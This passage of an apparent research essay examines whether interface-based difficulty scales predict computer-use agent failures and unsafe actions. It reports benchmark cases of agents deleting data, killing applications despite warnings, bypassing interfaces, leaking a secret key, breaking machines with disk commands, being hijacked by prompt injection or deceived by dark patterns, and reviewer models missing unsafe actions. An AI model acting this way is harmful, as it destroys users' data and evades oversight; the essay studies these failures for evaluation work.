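Here pᵢ is the chance of an error at step i, and hᵢ is the chance that this error does harm. The sum is the expected number of harmful errors in the task. When the sum is small, it is close to the chance of at least one harmful error.

Suppose an email program has a 32-pixel-wide Archive button with a Delete Forever button of the same size directly to its right, and deleting needs no confirmation. An agent whose clicks scatter horizontally with a standard deviation of 8 pixels misses Archive 4.6% of the time. Half of those misses land on Delete Forever, so the risk of permanently deleting the email is 2.3%. Now suppose the agent has to drop a slider handle inside a 10-pixel square. With the same scatter in both directions, it misses 78% of the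 time, but it can drag the handle again. If one miss in a thousand does lasting harm, the risk of lasting harm is 0.08%, lower than for the Archive click even though the agent misses far more often.

Clicking the button is therefore nearly 30 times as risky as dragging the slider, even though the drag is harder by Fitts's law. From 320 pixels away, the index of difficulty is 3.5 bits for the button and 5.0 bits for the slider handle.

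A design change can make the program safer without making it easier to use. With a 32-pixel gap between the two buttons, a click would have to land six standard deviations off to delete the email. The agent would still miss Archive 4.6% of the time, and the index of difficulty would not change, but almost none of the misses would do harm. A confirmation box that the agent answers correctly after 80% of its slips would cut the risk to about 0.5%. However, the KLM would predict a longer time for every deliberate deletion, because the box adds a round of thinking, pointing and clicking.

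Real slips are harder to forecast because scatter explains only some wrong clicks. *ConClick* found that most wrong clicks hit another control, often far from the target. The harm depends on which control the agent mistakes for the right one. Confusing Delete with Delete All is much worse than confusing Bold with Italic. Other common errors do little damage. In ComponentBench, agents often didn't press Apply, which fails the task but usually leaves the old settings in place.

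To use the decomposition, an analyst would need to list the likely mistakes at each step and find out what each one does. The human formulas could help estimate p, at least for aiming errors, but h would have to come from the software itself.

### Methods that predict errors

Safety engineers have methods that estimate the probability of an error instead of the time a task takes. *KRAIL* (2024) describes human reliability analysis as a systematic way to evaluate how likely human errors are in complex systems, such as nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. The probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. *Neural network based human reliability analysis method in production systems* (2022) gives the example of 10 errors in 20 opportunities, a probability of 50%. The analyst is also supposed to identify the consequences of each error, a step the KLM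 doesn't include.

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed for nuclear plants. Like the KLM, it breaks a procedure into small steps and assigns each a standard value, in this case an error probability. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress and for the way one error can make the next more likely.

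HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. J. C. Williams proposed it in the 1980s, and *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites applications to railway dispatching and to fires on passenger ships. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a few general types, each with its own basic error probability, and multiplies that probability by a factor for every condition that makes errors more likely:

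P = P₀ × Π [(Eᵢ − 1) × Aᵢ + 1]

P₀ is the basic probability for the type of task. Eᵢ is the largest factor by which condition i can multiply P₀, and Aᵢ is the analyst's judgment, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies.

HEART gives routine, highly practised, rapid work, such as closing customer accounts all day, a basic error probability of 0.02. If the software offers no obvious way to reverse a mistake, that probability can be multiplied by up to 8. An analyst who sets A, the proportion of this effect that applies, at 0.2 gets a factor of (8 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 2.4. If the software also gives poor feedback, with a maximum of 4 and an A of 0.5, the second factor is (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The estimated error probability is then 0.02 × 2.4 × 2.5 = 0.12, or about one error in eight closures.

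Critics object that the result depends heavily on A. If a second analyst set A at 0.6 for the missing undo, the estimate would rise from 12% to 26%. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the conditions act independently. But poor feedback and a missing undo may both matter because they stop people from correcting mistakes, so the analyst could be counting one problem twice.

HEART and THERP have had some success in tests. In the 1990s Barry Kirwan asked 30 assessors to estimate 30 error probabilities already known from records, each using HEART, THERP or a third method. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% were within a factor of three. That accuracy is useful for finding the weakest part of a power station's procedures, but for the account closures, a factor of ten in either direction gives a range from 1.2% to 100%.

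HEART's numbers describe people, so an analyst would have to measure new ones for agents. This should be easier in one way, because a developer can run the same agent through the same step thousands of times in a test environment, whereas *Neural network based human reliability analysis method in production systems* notes that collecting human data is not simple. But rare errors still take many runs to measure. An agent that makes no errors in 3,000 independent attempts could still have an error rate of up to about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level.

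Anyone who combined HEART with the slip decomposition would also have to choose where to count irreversibility, which raises the probability of error in HEART and the chance of harm in the decomposition. Counting it in both would exaggerate the risk.

### Unsafe on tasks the agent can do

If difficulty caused most unsafe actions, agents should be fairly safe on tasks they find easy. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) provides a good test of this. It adds hazards to 40 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete, producing 45 new tasks. The instructions are unchanged, and each task can still be completed safely. For example, one task is to clear the browsing history for YouTube, and the new version adds other websites to that history.

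Claude reached the requested result in all 45 tasks, which an ordinary success rate would score as 100%, but it broke at least one safety condition in 37.8% of them. Because the sample is small, the true violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. Claude did worst where the hazard was overwriting or deleting something, and best where it had to leave existing configuration entries alone.

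Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan designed the unsafe shortcuts to look plausible, and they often took less work than the safe route, so choosing one was not obviously a slip. For example, deleting the whole history may take fewer clicks than selecting only the YouTube entries. The KLM may therefore be more useful for comparing the two routes than for adding up the effort of the task. An analyst could calculate a total for each route and test whether agents take the unsafe one more often when it saves more steps. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan don't report the number of steps on each route, but an analyst could count them. GOMS already covers this kind of choice in its selection rules.

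When a second AI model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, reviewed each of Claude's actions before Claude carried it out, unsafe completions fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%, and the reviewer stopped one run that had previously been safe. Gemini judged 79.9% of actions correctly in a separate test, but it and the other reviewers were only 43% to 57% accurate on actions from the hazard tasks.

The results in *Just Do It!?* are even harder to explain by interface difficulty. Shayegani and colleagues added a paragraph to the models' instructions that asked them to pause before each step and reflect on the context. With the same screens, targets and menus, the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4 showed a harmful or senseless intention fell from 63.3% to 21.1%.

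Obstacles do seem to lead agents into riskier behaviour, though. Shayegani and colleagues asked agents to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, far larger than the disk. When the graphical program couldn't create it, agents turned to low-level disk commands, which sometimes left the computer unable to start. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that repeatedly killed LibreOffice after meeting an unexpected prompt, and ignored warnings about recovering documents.

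*OSWorld 2.0* also looked for such behaviour in 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Some of this may have been harmless, since a command can be a sensible alternative to clicking. Other actions were clearly unsafe. One agent published a project with a secret key in one of its files, and another used up the last space on a nearly full disk by downloading audio.

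On the same 108 tasks, GPT-5.5 bypassed the interface in 27 and Opus 4.7 in 45, mostly because Opus changed system settings in 35 tasks and GPT-5.5 in only 6. The two models fully completed almost the same share of tasks, 13% and 14%. A score based on the task alone could not have predicted which model would bypass the interface more often.

### When failure looks like safety

In tests of harmful requests, an agent can look safe because it isn't good enough to do the harm. The rate of completed harm is the product of two things:

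completed harm = share of tasks where the agent tries × share of those tries it completes

A harder interface lowers the completion share without making the agent more careful. *Just Do It!?* reports harmful intentions and their completion separately. The last column below divides completion by intention, assuming that agents completed only harm they had shown an intention to do.

| Model | Harmful intention, % of tasks | Harm completed, % of tasks | Completed share of intentions, % |
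|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8 | 17.7 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4 | 21.1 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4 | 54.1 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3 | 38.9 | 61 |

Llama showed intent to do harm more often than Claude but completed the harm less than half as often. If it had been as capable as Claude of carrying out its intentions, it would have completed the harm in about 55% of tasks.

Measuring completed harm can also miss damage done along the way. The requested swap partition was impossible to create, but an agent could break the computer by trying.

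Prompt injection tests show a similar gap. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that planted instructions hijacked web agents in up to 86% of cases in the WASP benchmark, but the agents completed the attacker's whole goal in only 17%. The WASP paper calls this "security by incompetence", a phrase also reported in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). This is poor protection to rely on because it should weaken as agents improve.

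In a misuse test, agents would probably complete less of the harm in tasks with many steps, so a higher human difficulty score would seem to predict safety. In a test of accidental slips, more steps would give the agent more chances to do damage. A benchmark that mixed the two could show no correlation between difficulty and harm, even if difficulty mattered in both.

RiOSWorld, for instance, has 254 tasks with hazards in the environment and 238 in which users make risky requests. On average, models showed risky intent in 84.93% of tasks and completed the risky action in 59.64%. For requests involving social media, the figures were 87.7% and 21.5%. Yang and colleagues made some risks easier to trigger because the agents were weak, and mostly kept tasks in which agents often triggered the risks. These choices are reasonable for finding vulnerabilities, but the resulting rates don't show how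 dangerous ordinary tasks are, and the choices may have removed some of the effect of difficulty.

To tell whether an agent defended itself or lacked the ability to carry out an attack, *Harness Matters* (2026) pairs each type of attack with ordinary tasks that test for that ability. An agent that resists the attack but passes the ordinary task is more likely to have defended itself. The study also found that harness design can substantially affect security, so the same model on the same website may have different rates of harm with different harnesses.

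### Deceptive designs

Deceptive interface designs, often called dark patterns, offer the closest comparison of what misleads people and agents. They push a user toward a choice that benefits the site's owner, for example by adding a warranty to the shopping basket or hiding the button that rejects cookies. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested six agents and 200 people on sites with these designs. On the 600 tasks made for the study, the designs worked on agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time and on people 31.0% of the time. Without the deceptive elements, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and none ended up with the unwanted result.

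The table shows how often each kind of design worked. The agent figures are plain averages over the six agents.

| Design | How it works | People, % | Agents, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes the user's preferred choice more work | 44.0 | 94 |
| Social proof | Claims that other people chose something | 17.7 | 86 |
| Sneaking | Adds costs or items without asking | 54.5 | 70 |
| Urgency | Uses countdowns and claims of scarcity | 22.7 | 69 |
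| Forced action | Presents an unwanted step as necessary | 33.8 | 62 |
| Misdirection | Steers with colours, layout or wording | 23.3 | 55 |

The correlation between the two columns of percentages is only 0.18, though six categories are too few to establish much. A scale based on what misleads people would have ranked social proof last, but it was the second most effective design against agents.

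Obstruction is the category a KLM could measure, since it adds steps to the choice the user wants. It was also the most effective against agents, which fits the idea that extra work pushes them toward unsafe choices. However, a message saying other shoppers are buying a product adds no steps and worked almost as well. Cuvin and colleagues don't report whether obstruction worked better when it added more steps, which would test the idea more directly.

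They do report that larger models and longer reasoning made agents easier to deceive, but weaker agents may again look safer partly because they fail more often. With a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash was deceived in 37.6% of attempts and reached the user's goal in 16.4%, so at least 46% ended in neither. With 16,384 tokens, it was deceived in 71.2% and reached the goal in 26.9%, so at most 29% ended in neither. Among attempts that ended in deception or success, at least 70% involved deception at the low limit and at least 73% at the high one. Longer reasoning may have made the model much better at getting to the end of a task without making it much easier to deceive.

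Longer reasoning misled the agent in at least one case. When it used few reasoning tokens, it dismissed a pop-up advertising an air fryer as marketing and chose a different air fryer. When it used many, it closed the same pop-up but later remembered it as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised one.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, recorded whether an agent was deceived and whether it completed the task. They ran six agents, all using GPT-4o, three times on each of 88 pairings of a task with one deceptive design. The last column below is calculated from their results.

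| Agent | Completed the task, % | Deceived, % of all attempts | Deceived, % of completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 59.8 | 69.3 | 77 |
| Skyvern | 56.4 | 72.3 | 72 |
| DoBrowser | 45.8 | 46.2 | 64 |
| Agent-E | 29.9 | 12.1 | 28 |
| WebArena | 22.9 | 14.9 | 22 |
| VisualWebArena | 18.6 | 31.4 | 31 |

Failing tasks wasn't the only reason the weaker agents avoided deception, because then the last column should be about the same for every agent, and it isn't. They may also have completed mainly the simplest tasks, where the deceptive element was easy to ignore. Ersoy and colleagues watched 50 recordings in which agents had failed the task without being deceived, and found that most had got stuck or stopped before the deception could take effect, while only a minority had avoided it on purpose.

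They then made one pop-up harder for agents to interpret, for example by replacing the text on its buttons with pictures of text. With visual changes alone, DoBrowser stopped completing the task and also stopped being deceived. It looked safer, but probably because it no longer knew what to click. Skyvern completed the task a third less often and was deceived as often as before. These results come from a few runs on a single pop-up, so the percentages are rough.

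Adding more deceptive elements to a page made agents less successful and easier to deceive. In one case, the Browser-Use agent ignored an advertisement asking for political donations when it was the only deceptive element, but clicked "donate now" when three obstructive pop-ups were also active. The agent read the page's code and could press buttons behind an open pop-up, which a person couldn't do. Ersoy and colleagues think the extra barriers confused it. But the pop-ups added manipulation as well as difficulty, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

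### Separating difficulty from danger

A direct test would vary a task's difficulty while keeping the hazard the same. Most safety benchmarks vary the hazard instead. *OSGuard* adds a hazard to a familiar task, and *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) changes only the evidence in a chart, leaving the workflow and available actions the same. A KLM analyst would calculate the same total time for the clicks in both versions, and any difference in the agent's actions must come from how it reads the chart.

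An experimenter could start with hazard tasks that an agent completes reliably, then enlarge the buttons, move a destructive control away from a safe one, or add steps to the safe route. The experimenter should record whether the agent finished as well as whether it did harm, because an agent that got stuck would otherwise count as safe. The grader would also need to watch the whole attempt. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which covers long tasks carried out with software tools, argues for this kind of grading because an agent can take unsafe steps and still end in a safe state.

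Task length might predict unsafe actions, because longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to do harm. If each action had an independent 0.1% chance of doing harm, an attempt with 318 actions, the average for Claude Opus 4.7 on *OSWorld 2.0*, would have a 27% chance of at least one harmful action. Task length could be tested sooner, because *OSWorld 2.0* already has estimated human times for all 108 tasks and labels for the unsafe behaviour of two models on them. It reports completion by human time but unsafe behaviour only by model, so it doesn't yet show whether longer tasks are more dangerous.

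## Can task features give evaluations a difficulty scale?

Task features can give agent evaluations a rough difficulty scale. Researchers have built such scales for coding and several other kinds of agent work. These scales rank new tasks moderately well if the tasks resemble those used to build the scale, and poorly if they don't. Nobody appears to have built one for computer-use agents from the features in the human interface formulas.

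A useful difficulty scale has to rank tasks before any agent attempts them and predict results on tasks that weren't used to fit it, including tasks in unfamiliar applications. The ranking has to hold across different agents, observation spaces and action spaces. It also has to keep separating likely successes from likely failures as agents improve.

Lewis (2026) sets a stricter standard in *General capability*. A capability measure should have equal units, like degrees Celsius, so that each unit stands for the same amount of improvement. Lewis argues that no existing AI measure meets this standard. A difficulty scale probably doesn't need equal units. If agents complete 60% of the tasks for which the scale predicts a 60% success rate, an evaluator can use it even if nobody can say whether the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 4 to 5.

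### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model of this kind in 1960, for educational tests:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β

P is the chance of success, θ is the ability of the person or agent, and β is the difficulty of the task. The left side is the log-odds of success, the same quantity as the logit in the option-count law. An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% of the time when it is one unit lower.

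To fit the model, an analyst starts with a table of which agents passed which tasks. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Only the differences between the numbers matter, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, often the average ability.

*CWE-bench* (2026) applies the model to 250 computer security tasks. On a task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77% for the strongest group of agents, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 42% for the weakest. The groups are 1.53 apart in log-odds, so on a harder task where the strongest group succeeds half the time, the weakest should succeed 18% of the time.

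That prediction depends on the model's main assumption, that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. A stronger agent does better on all of them, but if task A is harder than task B for one agent, it is harder for every agent.

### Building difficulty from features

The Rasch model gives every task its own difficulty, so it can't score a task that no agent has attempted. In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, which calculates difficulty from a task's features:

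β = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + constant

Each x is the amount of a feature in the task, and each w is that feature's weight, which is the same for all tasks and agents. Fischer tried the model on calculus problems, where the features were the differentiation rules a student had to apply. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes the model and its later extensions, and notes that researchers have rarely applied the more advanced ones to AI.

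The KLM has the same form as Fischer's model, with standard times in seconds as the weights. Fischer's model uses log-odds instead of seconds, and we need log-odds to forecast agent failures.

Suppose an analyst chooses three features for screen tasks: how narrow the smallest target is, how many similar options the agent has to choose among, and how many steps the task takes. All three are logarithmic:

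β = 0.6 × log₂(64/W) + 0.5 × log₂ K + 0.6 × log₂ n

W is the target's width in pixels, K is the number of similar options and n is the number of steps. The weights are only illustrative, but two of them are close to measured values. Laya's accuracy fell by about 0.5 units of log-odds with each doubling of the options. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 for each doubling of task length on software tasks, with length measured in human time. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

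The table applies the formula to three invented tasks and two agents with abilities of 4 and 6.

| Task | Width, pixels | Similar options | Steps | Difficulty | Success at ability 4, % | Success at ability 6, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a paper size | 32 | 8 | 4 | 3.3 | 67 | 94 |
| Remove a filter with a tiny X | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 62 | 92 |
| Copy an invoice into a form | 16 | 8 | 16 | 5.1 | 25 | 71 |

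The terms for the paper size task are 0.6 × 1, 0.5 × 3 and 0.6 × 2, which add up to 3.3. The invoice task is 1.8 units harder, so both agents' odds of success are about six times lower on it.

The logarithm of the step count is a reasonable feature if failures are rare. In that case, under the p^n formula, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the odds of failing, which adds 0.69 to the difficulty. When the agent already fails half the time, the same doubling cuts its success rate to 25% and adds 1.1, so a fixed weight on the logarithm can't fit both cases.

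Easy features can also offset hard ones in the model. A task with large buttons and few options gets a low difficulty score even if the agent fails it every time because it doesn't recognise that one step is a drag. Using the hardest step's features, as the example does with the smallest target, only partly solves this.

Fischer's original version assumes that the features explain difficulty completely, which is too much to expect of any real set of tasks. Later versions add a term for each task to represent the part of its difficulty that the features don't explain. On a good scale, these terms are small.

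### How well do features predict difficulty?

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) built a scale of this kind for coding agents. They fitted a Rasch model to public results on four benchmarks, then used linear regression to predict each task's difficulty from its features. Some features came from a language model that graded the tasks on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge they require.

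They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real Python software, their best predictor scored 0.841. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718, and a Rasch model fitted to all the results scored 0.945. The task features therefore provided about half of the Rasch model's improvement over the baseline, and roughly a third on the other three benchmarks.

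The predictor reached an AUC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified when its rated features came from the problem statement alone. Adding features from the existing code, the tests and the correct solution raised the AUC to 0.845. For a screen task, the nearest equivalent to this added information is the step-by-step method that a KLM analyst writes, so writing it out may be worth the extra work.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows that AUC can easily overstate how well a scale measures task difficulty. On the paper's data, a scale that gave every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because strong agents pass more often than weak ones whatever the task. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the score to 0.806, although such a scale can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Ge and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing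 their predictor with a baseline that already accounts for each agent's ability.

Krsteski and Meyer therefore tested whether predictions ranked tasks correctly within each benchmark. They used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics, web browsing and office work. Their features included the length of the task description and small language models' uncertainty in predicting each word of written reasoning about the task. With all the features combined, the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when it didn't. With description length alone, the correlations were 0.086 and 0.101.

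A correlation of 0.225 is too weak to forecast whether an agent will complete a particular job. In a separate comparison of fitting methods, plain linear regression correctly ordered pairs of tasks from an unseen benchmark about 60% of the time, and a random forest, which is more flexible, did so 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Linear regression may have transferred better because it was less able to fit the quirks of the benchmarks it was trained on, but the results varied so much between benchmarks that the difference could be chance.

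None of these features measures a button's width or the number of items in a menu. The human formulas might do better on screen tasks because they describe what the agent has to do, or they might do worse because today's agents seldom fail at the parts of a task that the formulas cover.

### Human completion time

The best-known difficulty scale for agents is the time a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as an inversion of models like Rasch's, which estimate difficulty from results. The paper uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty and predicts results from it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%, not the length of time the agent can work.

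The scale works well on the tasks METR designed it for. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI models, estimating each task's difficulty with a version of the Rasch model that lets difficulty follow human time along a curve instead of a straight line. Longer tasks were clearly harder overall, but the curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that took an engineer 25 minutes was therefore hardly any harder for an AI model than one that took 3.

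The flat stretch in this range is awkward for computer-use evaluations because the average *OS-Omni* task takes a person a little over three minutes, and many ordinary desktop jobs take between 2 and 30. It may be peculiar to METR's software tasks, but anyone who wants to use human time to measure the difficulty of screen tasks should check for one.

Tasks of similar length also differ widely in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast based on human completion time would be nearly the same for all of these tasks.

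The scale doesn't transfer well between kinds of work. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR estimated that time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. At 0.6 units per doubling, that gap corresponds to 3.2 to 4.0 units of difficulty. An agent that completed 90% of software tasks of a given length would complete only about 14% to 27% of computer-use tasks that took people just as long. The gap appeared both for web agents that received the page's underlying structure and for desktop agents that worked from images, so inaccurate clicking can't fully explain it.

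These estimates are rough and date from early 2025, and desktop agents have improved greatly since. METR had only overall OSWorld scores, so it couldn't test whether human time predicts success there. It assumed the relationship was as strong as on its own tasks. In other domains where it could test this, the results varied. Task length strongly predicted success in competitive programming, but the length of a video hardly affected whether models could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance coding job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

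Human times are also hard to measure. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the 228 software tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the rate at which they double by less than 10%. The scale is therefore better for measuring how fast agents are improving than for measuring what one agent can do.

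The scale needs constant work to stay useful as agents improve. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The agent was passing most of the tasks, and few very long ones remained to test its limits. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

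Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time a task takes people doesn't show whether it has a checkable answer or depends on taste, and agents seem to do worse on long tasks that depend on taste.

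METR and KLM also treat repetition differently, which matters for office work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel, while a KLM analyst would add up every repetition. Neither approach is obviously right for an agent that has to process a hundred receipts in one session, since it may lose its place halfway through.

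### Difficulty from agents' own results

An evaluator can use a Rasch model to estimate difficulty from the agents' passes and failures, without human time or task features. This gives the closest fit. Krsteski and Meyer report an AUC of 0.937 for their Rasch model, measured on the same results they used to fit it.

The obvious drawback is that agents have to attempt the tasks first. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. The method also can't estimate a task's difficulty properly if every agent passes or every agent fails, because any sufficiently low or high difficulty fits the results equally well. In *CWE-bench*, 66 of the 250 tasks had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability. This leaves room to measure improvement in better agents, but harder tasks have fewer successes from which to estimate their difficulty.

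An estimated difficulty can also hide a broken task. Krsteski and Meyer give the example of a software repair task whose instructions were missing information. Agents succeeded on it 9% of the time, so the model placed it among the hardest tasks in its benchmark, but the task's features predicted average difficulty. A large gap between the estimated and predicted difficulty is a good reason to inspect a task, so a feature-based scale can be useful even if its forecasts are mediocre.

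Difficulty estimated from agents' results depends on which agents were tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* warns that results which depend on the mix of models would need reconsidering every year as new generations appear. These estimates are therefore best used as the target for a feature-based scale to predict.

### Rated demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents ADeLe, a compromise between measuring task features and asking for an opinion about difficulty. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability and kind of knowledge a task demands. The ratings don't depend on how other agents performed, so they stay the same when new models arrive. ADeLe also keeps the demands separate, whereas Fischer's model adds them into one number. With separate ratings, an evaluator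 can see, for example, that an agent reasons well but lacks specialist knowledge.

A similar profile for screen agents could rate aiming, reading, planning and checking separately. ADeLe's rubrics were designed for language tasks, so screen tasks would need new ones for actions like dragging a handle or noticing that a page hasn't saved.

Some evidence suggests that such ratings would help. In ComponentBench, GPT-5.2 Pro's ratings of required precision were the best single predictor of failure. Ge and colleagues' rated features predicted results on two unseen coding benchmarks better than a numerical summary of the text did, with AUCs of 0.696 and 0.743 compared with 0.667 and 0.724.

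The weakness, as with the ComponentBench ratings, is that the rater may be using information about past agents' failures. A high rating for sliders might stop predicting failure once agents learned to use them. A width measured in pixels doesn't depend on how past agents performed.

### The same task in another interface

The strongest objection to any single scale is that changing what the agent sees can change which tasks are hard. If the agent receives an accessibility tree instead of pixels, neither the paper-size task nor the filter-removal task requires aiming. Setting the weight for precision to zero lowers the difficulty of the paper-size task from 3.3 to 2.7 and that of the filter task from 3.5 to 1.7, so the filter task goes from being the harder of the two to the easier.

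The Rasch model can account for an interface that makes every task easier by the same amount, because the effect is equivalent to an increase in ability. Ge and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding. They estimated separate abilities for the language model and its harness, and the sum predicted results for new combinations almost as well as a predictor that had access to those results (AUC of 0.930 compared with 0.949 on SWE-bench Verified). The small gap suggests that harnesses do little besides raise or lower performance on all tasks together.

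Screen tasks don't seem to behave this way. GPT-5.4's results on ComponentBench, converted to log-odds, imply that medium clutter adds about 0.85 to a task's difficulty with pixel control and nothing with the accessibility tree. Test designers call this differential item functioning. For example, a mathematics question in complicated English is harder for students still learning the language than for other students who are equally good at mathematics, so a single difficulty would be wrong for both groups.

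The natural reply is to fit a separate scale for each observation and action space. The features would stay the same, but their weights could differ, so precision might have a weight of 0.6 with pixels and zero with the tree. This would keep the refitting view but give up the task view, because difficulty would be a property of the task and interface together.

A separate scale for each space needs much more data, because with seven features and four spaces an analyst has to estimate 28 weights instead of seven. ComponentBench, with 2,910 tasks, could support that, but OSWorld 2.0 couldn't with its 108, especially if some had to be held out for testing. A simpler model would let only the weights for precision and clutter vary between spaces and share the other five, which leaves 13 to estimate.

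Scores on the pixel and tree scales would also no longer be comparable unless some of the same agents attempted the same tasks in both spaces, which would let the analyst align the scales. Many agents can now click, read a tree and write code within one attempt, so an analyst who doesn't know which route an agent will take can't know which weights to use. The best available option may be to calculate a difficulty for each route and estimate how often agents choose it, but that requires another model with its own errors.

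### What a risk evaluation needs as well

A risk evaluation also needs to rate consequences separately from difficulty, as in the slip-risk decomposition. An evaluator can do this before testing, based on the software and the account the agent can use. The rating should record what the agent could delete, send, buy or publish, whether anyone could reverse the action, and how many people it would affect. The rating would change with the agent's permissions even if the buttons stayed the same.

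The total harm also depends on the number of attempts. An agent with an ability of 6 fails the paper-size task 6.3% of the time, or about 63 times in 1,000 attempts. An agent with an ability of 8 fails it only 0.9% of the time, but if people trust it with 10,000 attempts, it fails about 90 times. The total harm can therefore rise even though the failure rate has fallen by a factor of seven.

Difficulty could still help predict some unsafe actions that aren't slips. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that agents near the limit of their competence may exploit shortcuts. If so, unsafe workarounds should become more common as a task's difficulty approaches or exceeds the agent's ability. An evaluator who has measured both difficulty and ability could test this. A count of clicks alone wouldn't be enough, because the same task can be near one agent's limit and trivial for another.

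### A decisive study

To settle whether interface features are useful, a study would need more applications than most benchmarks have. Suppose researchers choose 30 applications and write 20 tasks for each. Before running any agent, they write out a method for each task, use a program to measure target widths, option counts and clutter, and publish these features. They also time practised users on the tasks.

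They then fit the weights on 20 applications and predict the results on the other 10. Splitting the tasks at random would make the test too easy, because an agent that can't operate one application's date picker will fail several of that application's tasks for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian also kept related tasks together when they tested their predictions.

Five agents from different developers could attempt each of the 600 tasks three times in each of three observation and action spaces, for a total of 27,000 attempts. This would cost roughly $4,600 to $78,000 at the $0.17 to $2.90 per attempt that Artificial Analysis paid on its office tasks. Adding repetitions would provide less information than adding tasks, because repeated runs tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI model repeated a task, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases,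 compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

To test whether the scale still works for new agents, the researchers should fit the weights without the newest agent. They can then estimate that agent's ability from the first 20 applications and predict its results on the last ten. If the weight for precision comes from older agents that often missed small buttons, the scale will overestimate how hard small-button tasks are for a new agent that doesn't often miss.

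The feature-based scale has to predict results better than step count alone and human time alone, each fitted to the same results. A KLM total and the length of the instructions are also useful baselines. The researchers should compare rankings within each application, so that a scale can't score well just by separating hard applications from easy ones. They should also check the predicted probabilities, for example with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. With 200 test tasks, a correlation has to be at least 0.14 to be distinguished from chance.

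It would still be hard to separate the effects of features that occur together, such as a window splitter being narrow and having to be dragged. The researchers should therefore build a second version of perhaps 60 of the tasks, changing only one feature in each, such as the width of a button or the number of similar menu items, and check whether success changes as much as the fitted weight predicts.

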